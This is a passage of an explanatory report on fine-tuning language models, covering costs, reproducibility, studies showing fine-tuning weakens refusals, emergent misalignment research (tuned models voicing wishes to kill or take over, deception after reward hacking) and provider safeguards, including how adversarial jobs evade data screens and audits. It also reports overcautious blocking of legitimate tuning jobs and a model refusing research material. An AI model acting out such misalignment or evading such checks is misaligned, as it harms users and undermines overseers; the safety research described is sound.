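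The data often costs more than the training. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* reports training over 40,000 small adapters, and training one for Qwen3-4B took 29 seconds and cost 1.6 cents. Generating training data for one of the paper's tasks with GPT-4o mini cost about $120, as much as training 7,400 such adapters. Labels from human experts would usually cost even more.

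The cost of running the model can also reverse the advantage. Keeping an H100 on all the time costs about $1,440 a month at the same rate. For the support firm with 500,000 requests a month, the extra prompt instructions cost about $75 in the earlier estimate. A dedicated GPU makes sense only if the firm has much more work for it, needs to keep its data in-house, or can't get good enough results from a prompt. Otherwise, a host that serves many customers' adapters on one base model is likely to be cheaper.

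*ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025) reports scores and costs for classifying reviews as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4o tuned through the API scored 87.0 and cost $138 with a minimal prompt, and scored 86.7 and cost $276 with a fuller one. An untuned GPT-4o scored 83.5 and cost $53 when given predictions from ELECTRA, a much smaller open model that the researchers had tuned themselves. These predictions helped the untuned GPT-4o but lowered the score of a tuned one.

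### Reproducing a result

Anyone repeating an experiment with a fine-tuning API can reuse the data and the published settings, but depends on the provider for the rest. Even the training method can be uncertain. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) states that OpenAI's API updates all of a model's parameters. But Wu and colleagues found no details in OpenAI's documentation about whether the API used LoRA, and Microsoft says it uses LoRA to tune OpenAI's models on Foundry.

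The researchers in the warmth study also wanted to train GPT-4o the same way as four open models. They couldn't see GPT-4o's learning rate, so they ran preliminary experiments, chose a learning-rate multiplier of 0.25 and checked that GPT-4o became warmer at a similar pace to the open models. They saved eight checkpoints of each open model but only four of GPT-4o, partly because of the API's limits. In a bar exam study cited by Miller and colleagues, researchers who tuned GPT-3.5 complained that OpenAI's documentation limited how well they could interpret the settings they had changed.

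Later changes to the service, such as OpenAI's lower data limit and its shutdown of tuned models, can make it impossible to repeat a study exactly. Researchers can still run FineTuneBench's questions on other models, but this would test its general conclusion, not its original scores.

With open weights, researchers can publish nearly everything others need to repeat their work. The configuration files for *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* give the exact version of each base model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) lists the LoRA rank, learning rate, random seed and other settings, and reports 457 processor-hours of training. Repeating that training would cost about $900 at $2 per processor-hour. The researchers also released their tuned models, so others can examine the same weights without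 training.

Releasing the weights matters because training again with the same settings can produce a different model. *Harness-Zero* trained a model on spreadsheet tasks with three random seeds, and the runs solved 43%, 44% and 49% of the test tasks, compared with 31% before training. Tuning clearly helped, but a reader who saw only the best run would overestimate the average gain by about four percentage points.

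An open model's score can also depend on a closed model. Moradi and colleagues published their code, data and configurations, but they used GPT-4o to grade every answer, and Microsoft retired its base version from its platform on 1 October 2026. Someone who retrains Ministral now may have to use a different grader, which could change the scores even if the answers are identical. Publishing the original answers along with the weights lets others grade the old and new answers with the same model.

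## How does fine-tuning change a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning can make a model better at a new task and also worse at refusing harmful requests. After pretraining, developers train chat models to refuse such requests, so refusals depend on the same weights that later fine-tuning changes.

### Why refusals weaken

Supervised fine-tuning computes the loss only on the examples in the new training file. If that file contains no refusals, the loss doesn't rise when the model stops refusing.

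A toy model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new data and r the gradient of the loss on a set of refusals. One training step with learning rate η changes the refusal loss by roughly −η(g · r). If g is (2, −1), r is (−1, 1) and η is 0.01, the step lowers the new-data loss by 0.05 and raises the refusal loss by 0.03. Adding the refusals to the training data gives a combined gradient, g + r, of (1, 0). The step then lowers the new-data loss by only 0.02 and still raises the refusal loss by 0.01.

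Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggest that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards because the model forgets its earlier safety training and because helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. A file of thousands of instructions, each followed by a helpful answer, trains the model to comply and includes no examples of refusal. LoRA doesn't prevent this, because its adapter affects every answer.

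A filter is a separate program, often another model, that checks requests to the model or its answers. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter, but may produce more harmful answers for it to stop. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful answers, and tuning raises the share of answers that are harmful from 5.5% to 31.8%. The share of all answers that are harmful and get past the filter then rises from about 0.6% to 3.2%. Fine-tuning is more likely to affect a probe than a filter, because a probe reads the tuned model's activations.

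### Harmless training data

The 5.5% and 31.8% are real measurements. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines, for one epoch each. Their data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about pictures. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many answers got the worst rating:

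| Model and training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning made models less safe both through the API and on open weights. For Llama, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further, but extra epochs didn't always do so. Safety fell more in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still about four times what it was before fine-tuning.

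Both models are now old, and each result in the table comes from one model and one set of answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much such results vary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on a subset of Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They repeated every run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. With a control experiment, this produced 150 checkpoints.

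The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and the score was the share of requests that a model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for both models and both datasets, but the size of the increase was uncertain. Two Llama models tuned on Dolly for four epochs, with only the random seed changed, fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. A developer who tried a repair on one model and saw a five-point improvement therefore couldn't tell whether the repair had worked.

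Asking the same model the same questions again also changed its score, usually by more for tuned models than for the originals. In one case, a tuned Llama model criticised a racist request on one attempt and complied on another. These repeated tests used a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral.

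The control experiment tested whether training caused the damage regardless of what the data contained. Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, and one epoch of training on its own Dolly answers made Llama slightly safer. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from new content or formatting, rather than from LoRA or low-precision weights.

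The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned, but it links to model names that Meta and Mistral use for versions without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, the models had few trained refusals to lose.

### The same test through OpenAI's interface

Fraser and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o mini on both datasets through OpenAI's web interface. These tuned models, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original. But when they did comply, some of their answers contained threats or sexual insults that the researchers hadn't seen from the original model, which counting only refusals would not have revealed.

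The researchers couldn't find out why the score improved. The interface didn't specify the training method. The training log showed a 13-minute evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies before the model became available. Such a check could block an unsafe model, but wouldn't by itself make one safer. OpenAI may also have added safety examples to the training or filtered the model's answers, and a customer can't tell whether an improvement came from these measures or from their own data.

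Cost and OpenAI's usage rules also limited the experiment. A fine-tuning job cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so the researchers repeated only the Alpaca job with different seeds. OpenAI then flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because SORRY-Bench includes requests for political persuasion, and they dropped ten questions before continuing.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had become less safe two years earlier, so OpenAI may have improved its protections since then, but the models and tests differ too much to be sure. Customers still have reason to test the fine-tuned model, because OpenAI's check can't cover every use they have in mind.

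### Tuned models that people share

Many organisations skip training and download a model that someone else has tuned. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, published in November, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested such models from Hugging Face. Their main groups were eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks and scored each model from 0 to 100 on four measures. Higher scores are better on all four, so a model that refuses harmless requests loses points on the third.

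The Llama group has a flaw. It includes the plain Llama-3.2-1B, which is the pretrained model from which Meta made the instruction-tuned one, so nobody could have removed its safety training. The middle column leaves it out:

| Average change from the instruction-tuned model | Llama, all eight | Llama, without the pretrained model | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | −3.1 | +0.7 |
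| Refusing help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | +2.6 | +2.4 | −20.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.0 | −9.2 |

The Llama group's cyber decline almost disappears without the pretrained model. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen model, lost 13 points on harmful requests, while Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama model, gained 6. Another Qwen model gained 18 points on harmful requests but lost 30 on harmless ones, so it would have looked like a clear improvement on an ordinary safety test. The results can't be used to estimate how often tuned models on Hugging Face lose their safeguards, because each group includes a model whose maker deliberately made it less safe, and Han and Takahashi chose models with well-documented training.

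The scoring is also uncertain. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. With a single judge, the repair described next would sometimes appear to reduce safety instead of improving it.

### A repair without retraining

To repair a fine-tuned model, Han and Takahashi first average the original instruction-tuned model's activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which a rank-1 adapter then strengthens in the fine-tuned model. The version they used for Llama increases an output's component along that direction by 20%. The same adapter fits all models tuned from the same original, and calculating it takes one or two minutes on an older data-centre processor.

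They compared it with two earlier repairs on the eight Llama models. SafetyLock changes activations while the model runs, and RESTA adds a large set of weight changes:

| Models | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned original | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Tuned, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
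| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |

The new adapter did best on harmful requests, and RESTA caused fewer needless refusals. None of the repairs restored general ability, but the original model scored only 16.9, so the measure is not very informative for models of this size. The adapter lowered the overall score of three of the eight models. On four larger Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, it improved refusals of harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score on harmless ones by 7.6 points.

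The researchers calculated the direction from 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and tested it on the other 40%, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds of requests. They also didn't test prompts that attackers had optimised against the repaired models.

### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals gives harmful answers only when someone asks for them. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model give malicious answers even to unrelated, often ordinary questions.

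In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it express harmful aims in unrelated answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world in answers unrelated to code. The training data contained no such statements.

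Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code in an educational setting, such as material for a security course. The second control used nearly the same code as the training that produced the effect, but the apparent intention behind the answers was different, so the flaws alone couldn't explain the change.

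The tuned model's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen before the experiment. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which was meant to exclude nonsense.

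Betley and colleagues also found the effect in open-weight models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Because Qwen's weights are open, other researchers could look for a cause inside the model, which customers of OpenAI's API could not do.

### What researchers found inside the models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI could examine GPT-4o directly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they first widened the experiment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any field caused broad misalignment, and training on correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who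 needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. The search had three steps:

1. They recorded the features before and after fine-tuning, on test questions that can bring out misaligned answers.
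2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen and selected 1,000 candidates.
3. They strengthened each candidate in the original GPT-4o and weakened it in the misaligned versions, to find the features that controlled the behaviour.

The strongest result involved a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

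This suggests why the effect spreads so far. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters. When the fine-tuning data contains bad code or bad advice, strengthening a malicious character reduces the loss by making such outputs more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

The feature also became more active before behaviour tests detected misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. With 5% bad data, the feature was more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A customer who could only ask the tuned model questions would have concluded that the 5% mixture was safe.

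Reinforcement learning had similar effects. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers, and its reasoning sometimes included references to adopting a "bad boy" persona. Customers using OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) saw only a count of reasoning tokens, so they would have missed this. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed 0% misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive. A customer with a badly designed grader could therefore cause a problem that a standard test doesn't detect.

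Open weights allowed a more direct test of whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the same answers through the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, describing the speaker once as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's activations pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference.

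The intervention also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in its training data, which is a serious drawback. Removing the directions from the weights after training didn't work, because the misalignment could return through the edited weights. Nadaf worked alone and tested only one model, so other researchers need to confirm the mechanism in other models. Still, his results and those of Wang and colleagues both suggest that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already contains.

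### Replications that failed or found less

Nadaf didn't reproduce the educational control's result in his models' answers. On the eight standard questions, his models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. He found a difference in the expected direction only in his measurements of the first training step.

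Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger replication with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories. One sentence began to describe how the speaker reacted when someone they trusted betrayed them. In the completion from the DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship. The version trained on insecure code described threatening and shooting the person.

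GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs, and three others showed it in one. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size is the main predictor and that consistent misalignment appears only above 200 billion parameters.

That threshold may apply to insecure code, but it doesn't hold for bad advice. All 12 open-weight models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, though some of the test questions were also about safety and harm. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The choice of data therefore matters at least as much as model size, and small models can't be assumed safe.

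Newer models also vary in how susceptible they are to misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) benchmarked eight open-weight models and found that Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B were the least susceptible. LoRA may have changed Qwen3.8-27B less than the others, so it might not resist stronger training. All eight models became less coherent, which can look like misalignment if the scoring doesn't separate the two.

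*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did produce misalignment, but that the effect was highly sensitive to small details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, though much of this rapid reversal was an effect of answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Preventing and repairing it

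Stopping training early is the simplest way to prevent emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, the models usually learned the task first and became misaligned later. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. This worked less well for medical advice, where the harmful behaviour and the task were too closely related. The task in the code experiments was to write insecure code, so those figures are better evidence that misalignment comes after task learning than of how much performance an ordinary user would keep.

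Early stopping within an epoch requires checkpoints saved during that epoch, and a user with the weights can save as many as necessary. OpenAI provides only one checkpoint per epoch, so its customers can't use early stopping in a one-epoch job like this one. Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. API customers therefore have at least one useful setting, the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, and a better one may exist.

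Further training can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o version that had learned from insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Some other kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original levels even after 180 steps.

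A low misalignment score after such a repair may be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three methods: training on good data afterwards, mixing good data into the bad, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. All three could produce a model that passed standard tests but became broadly misaligned again in particular contexts. The triggers were sometimes hard to predict, so a developer can't simply list and test them all.

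### Testing a tuned model

The original model's safety results don't carry over to a tuned version, whether a provider trained it or the user did. The best comparison gives both models the same questions, system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and temperature, and collects several answers to each question. It also includes harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and ordinary questions unrelated to the tuning task. Some prompts should resemble the training data, since the tuned model could behave differently only on prompts like those, and a narrow test could miss it.

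If a model gives no misaligned answers in n independent attempts, its true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. That is nearly 7% for 44 answers and about 0.4% for 720, the number Schreiber and Goldstein collected from each model. Repeating the same few questions gives less assurance than this, because the answers aren't independent.

How much testing a model needs can depend on what it is able to do. If the support firm's software accepts only the names of its three teams, harmful text from the routing model never reaches a customer. A model that drafts replies needs much broader tests, and each new version needs them too, because even a run with the same data and settings can produce a less safe model. If a new version fails them, an API customer can return to the base model or an earlier version that the provider still serves. A user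 with a separate LoRA adapter can detach it.

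## Which safeguards can a provider apply to fine-tuning?

When a customer tunes a closed model, the provider receives the training data, runs the training and serves the finished model. It can apply safeguards at every stage:

| Safeguard | What it can detect or prevent | Main cost | Providers that document it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying the customer | Anonymous misuse, and suspended customers who return | Delay; some legitimate customers may not qualify | Microsoft, for GPT-5 tuning; Amazon, for looser moderation |
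| Limiting which models are tunable | Misuse of the strongest models' abilities | Customers have to tune older or smaller models | All, through their lists of tunable models |
| Screening training data | Openly harmful examples | Delay and wrongly refused files | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Constraining the training | Some loss of safeguards, whatever its cause | The model may learn the task less well | Anthropic, without details |
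| Testing the tuned model | Harmful answers to the test questions | Computation and wrongly blocked models | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Text that a classifier recognises as harmful | Wrongly blocked text | Google, Amazon, Microsoft |
| Monitoring and suspension | Misuse that appears only after release | Less privacy | Google, Amazon |

### Customers and models

A provider that knows who its customers are can hold them responsible, but an approved customer may still have bad intentions. Microsoft requires approval to fine-tune GPT-5. Anthropic required customers to request access through AWS when fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku was in preview. Either requirement could serve to ration capacity as much as to check for misuse.

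Amazon lets organisations loosen the content moderation of Nova Lite and Nova Pro if Amazon approves their business reason for processing or generating sensitive content, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025).

Foundry customers can also have a second person review each tuned model before anyone uses it. According to Microsoft, ordinary users can train a model there, but only people with the owner role can deploy it.

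Limiting which models customers can fine-tune works even if every other check fails. Stanford HAI suggested in a policy brief that harmful tuning mostly removes a model's safeguards and exposes behaviour it was already capable of. If so, the base model's abilities largely determine how much harm a tuned version can do. Most providers don't offer their strongest models for tuning, though perhaps for commercial reasons.

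### Screening the data and constraining the training

OpenAI automatically screens a training file when the customer starts a fine-tuning job with it, not at upload. For reinforcement fine-tuning, it screens the test file too. Large files take longer to screen, but a customer can reuse a file that has passed without waiting again.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The check covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. Microsoft says it doesn't store training data in connection with these evaluations.

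A screen for harmful content can block useful work. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums, including insults, threats and explicit content, and raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. A training file for that task has to contain abusive comments, so a screen that doesn't account for the labels and the file's purpose could reject it.

During training, a provider can add examples of refusals to the customer's data, drop suspicious examples or suppress activations linked to unwanted behaviour. Anthropic claimed that its tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's "low risk of harmful outputs", but its announcement did not describe the technique or report any safety measurements.

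The results described earlier suggest that such methods help only partly. Added safety examples didn't restore GPT-3.5 Turbo's original level of safety, and Nadaf's intervention blocked learning as well as misalignment. Unannounced changes to the training also make a model harder to study, as Fraser and colleagues found with GPT-4o mini.

### Testing the tuned model

OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, instructions for self-harm, advice on illegal acts and sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number. If too many examples fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. A customer who pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job to try the unfinished model has to wait for the same kind of screening. OpenAI doesn't bill for the time these tests take.

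Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories as the data check. If the rate is too high, the model can't be deployed and the customer doesn't pay for the training run. Microsoft keeps only a record of whether the model passed. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters.

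Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training, in which the customer chooses quality measures such as fluency. A poor score doesn't block the model. Google Cloud's December 2025 overview of supervised tuning describes neither a safety screen for the data nor a safety test before release, though Google may still run such checks.

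Chance can affect whether a model passes a pass-or-fail test. If an acceptable model has an independent 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. A tuned model's safety score can also vary with the random seed, so a customer whose model scores near the threshold could pass with one training run and fail with the next.

### Filters, monitoring and suspension

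A content filter can stop harmful output even when tuning has weakened the model's refusals. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, Google's filters block output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. Customers can set a blocking threshold for each category of harm, based on how likely or severe the harm is. Google calls these filters robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model, but acknowledges that they can miss harmful content and block harmless content. The filters check only responses, so Google needs other tools to detect harmful prompts.

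Amazon's customisable moderation covers safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. AWS keeps some controls fixed for every customer, including those that protect children and privacy.

Monitoring can reveal misuse that no test before release anticipated. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out three sets of rules:

| Models on Google's platform | What Google may record | Storage | Human review |
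|---|---|---|---|
| Most Google models | Prompts, if automated classifiers detect suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Yes, but customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from logging by default |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Flagged prompts, with the same customers exempt by default |
| "Advanced AI" from other companies, such as GPT Astra and Claude Mythos | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Flagged prompts |

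Tuned versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash appear to fall under the rules for most Google models. If so, a large customer with a Master Agreement could run one without Google recording any prompts for abuse monitoring, unless the customer had agreed otherwise. Google sensibly applies stricter rules to models with more dangerous abilities, but whether a customer has changed a model doesn't affect which rules apply. For "Advanced AI", an authorised person at the customer must accept additional safety terms once per project.

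Amazon uses classifiers to look for harmful content in the use of customised models, and no person reads the inputs or outputs, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. This protects confidential data, but a classifier alone may struggle to distinguish an attack from a security exercise.

When Google finds apparent abuse, it may ask the customer for clarification. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or recurring, Google may suspend or end access. Suspension stops the customer from using a tuned closed model, because they have no copy of the weights to run elsewhere, but it can't undo harm from answers the model has already given.

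### How companies compared in July 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared seven AI companies in July 2025:

| Company | Weights | Closed models open to tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier models closed | Claude 3 Haiku |
| DeepSeek | Frontier models released | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier models closed; Gemma released | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
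| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick released | None listed |
| OpenAI | Frontier models closed | GPT-4o, o4-mini |
| xAI | Frontier models closed; Grok 1 released | None listed |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 Z1 32B released | None listed |

The comparison lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as having "safety mitigations" for tuning, but doesn't rate how well they work. Its linked source for Google is a page about adjustable safety settings, which is evidence that Google offers filters, but not that it checks training data or tuned models.

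Much of the table is now out of date. Anthropic has retired Claude 3 Haiku, Google has opened newer Gemini models to fine-tuning, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, though it has not cited safety as the reason. OpenAI has released the gpt-oss weights, and Meta has moved to a closed model.

### Why screening the data isn't enough

Training examples that look harmless individually can still change a model in harmful ways. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) confirmed this with models tuned through OpenAI's API. Screening the data therefore can't show by itself whether a fine-tuning job is safe, but providers can also test the tuned model, monitor its use and withdraw it.

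Egler and colleagues tried to improve the check before release. They gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after tuning, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times each. The table shows the share of harmful audits it flagged at two rates of false alarms:

| What the agent could use | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
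|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful questions | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All the tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The combination found far more harmful cases than either the data or the standard questions alone, but still missed over 40% of them. Egler and colleagues chose harmful models that had already evaded existing defences, so the agent might do better on cruder misuse.

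The false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks because it is based on only 100 audits of harmless models, so a single audit accounts for 1%. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the fully equipped agent's detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some of its false alarms may have been reasonable, because fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A provider therefore has to decide whether to block a model based on the customer's intentions or the model's behaviour.

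### How many flagged jobs are harmful?

Like the Gemini probe described earlier, a screen for tuning jobs can raise mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. Its screen flags 90% of harmful jobs and 1% of harmless ones:

| Jobs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |

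Only 9 of about 109 flagged jobs, or 8%, are harmful. Reviewing every flagged job for 30 minutes would take the provider about 55 hours. Blocking them all automatically would stop the nine harmful jobs but also turn away about 100 legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful jobs could do serious damage.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful, the same screen would flag 90 of them and 99 harmless jobs, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct.

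A second check can reduce either missed jobs or false alarms, depending on how the provider uses it. Suppose a test of the tuned model has the same error rates as the data screen, and the two make their mistakes independently:

- If failing either check blocks a job, the provider stops 9.9 of the 10 harmful jobs on average, but also about 199 harmless ones.
- If only failing both blocks a job, it stops 8.1 harmful jobs and one harmless one.

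OpenAI and Microsoft require a job to pass both a data screen before training and a model test afterwards, which is stricter than requiring it to pass only one. Using both checks is likely to improve detection less in practice than in theory, because a job designed to look harmless may pass both.

### Legitimate jobs and safety research

OpenAI customers have described refusals that look like false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer had files for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini rejected as unsafe. The customer said the content was clean and fully complied with OpenAI's policies, and could find no clear explanation of what triggered the block. The title of another thread on the forum describes a file that passed OpenAI's public moderation tool but failed the fine-tuning screen.

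Customers have made similar complaints about the tests after training. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan steps for analysing data. An earlier dataset that had passed OpenAI's tests now failed with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and that the customer might need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job. A thread listed on OpenAI's forum in November 2025 was about a set of maths problems that failed reinforcement fine-tuning on safety grounds.

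Sometimes a fine-tuning job fails because of an error in the test itself. Threads from March and May 2026, the later one listed on OpenAI's forum, describe failures caused by internal errors in a test called `refusals_v3`. The customer can't use the model after such a failure, even though the failure provides no evidence against the model.

These accounts come from customers, and outsiders can't inspect the data. The accounts also don't show how often OpenAI refuses legitimate jobs, since people whose jobs succeed have little reason to post. They do show that customers who get an unexplained refusal have to guess what to change. Microsoft and OpenAI both name the categories that a tuned model fails, which is more useful but could also help someone evade the tests.

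Safeguards can hinder safety researchers, who often need harmful examples. To study how bad advice changes a model, they have to train on bad advice, and screening the file can't reliably reveal their purpose. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account over their testing. Safeguards can also interfere with detecting misuse. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as their auditor because the protections on the more capable Claude Opus 4 made it refuse some of the material.

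A provider could verify researchers and let those it approves fine-tune models on harmful data, while keeping the resulting models under its control. Google's platform supports a similar arrangement for model use, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets enrolled customers use certain Claude models for security work under closer monitoring.

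## Which safeguards remain once the weights are released?

A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, see how people use them or make anyone install an update. Most of a provider's safeguards depend on the provider running the model, so a developer that releases weights has to put safeguards in place beforehand or rely on other organisations to apply them later.

### What release changes

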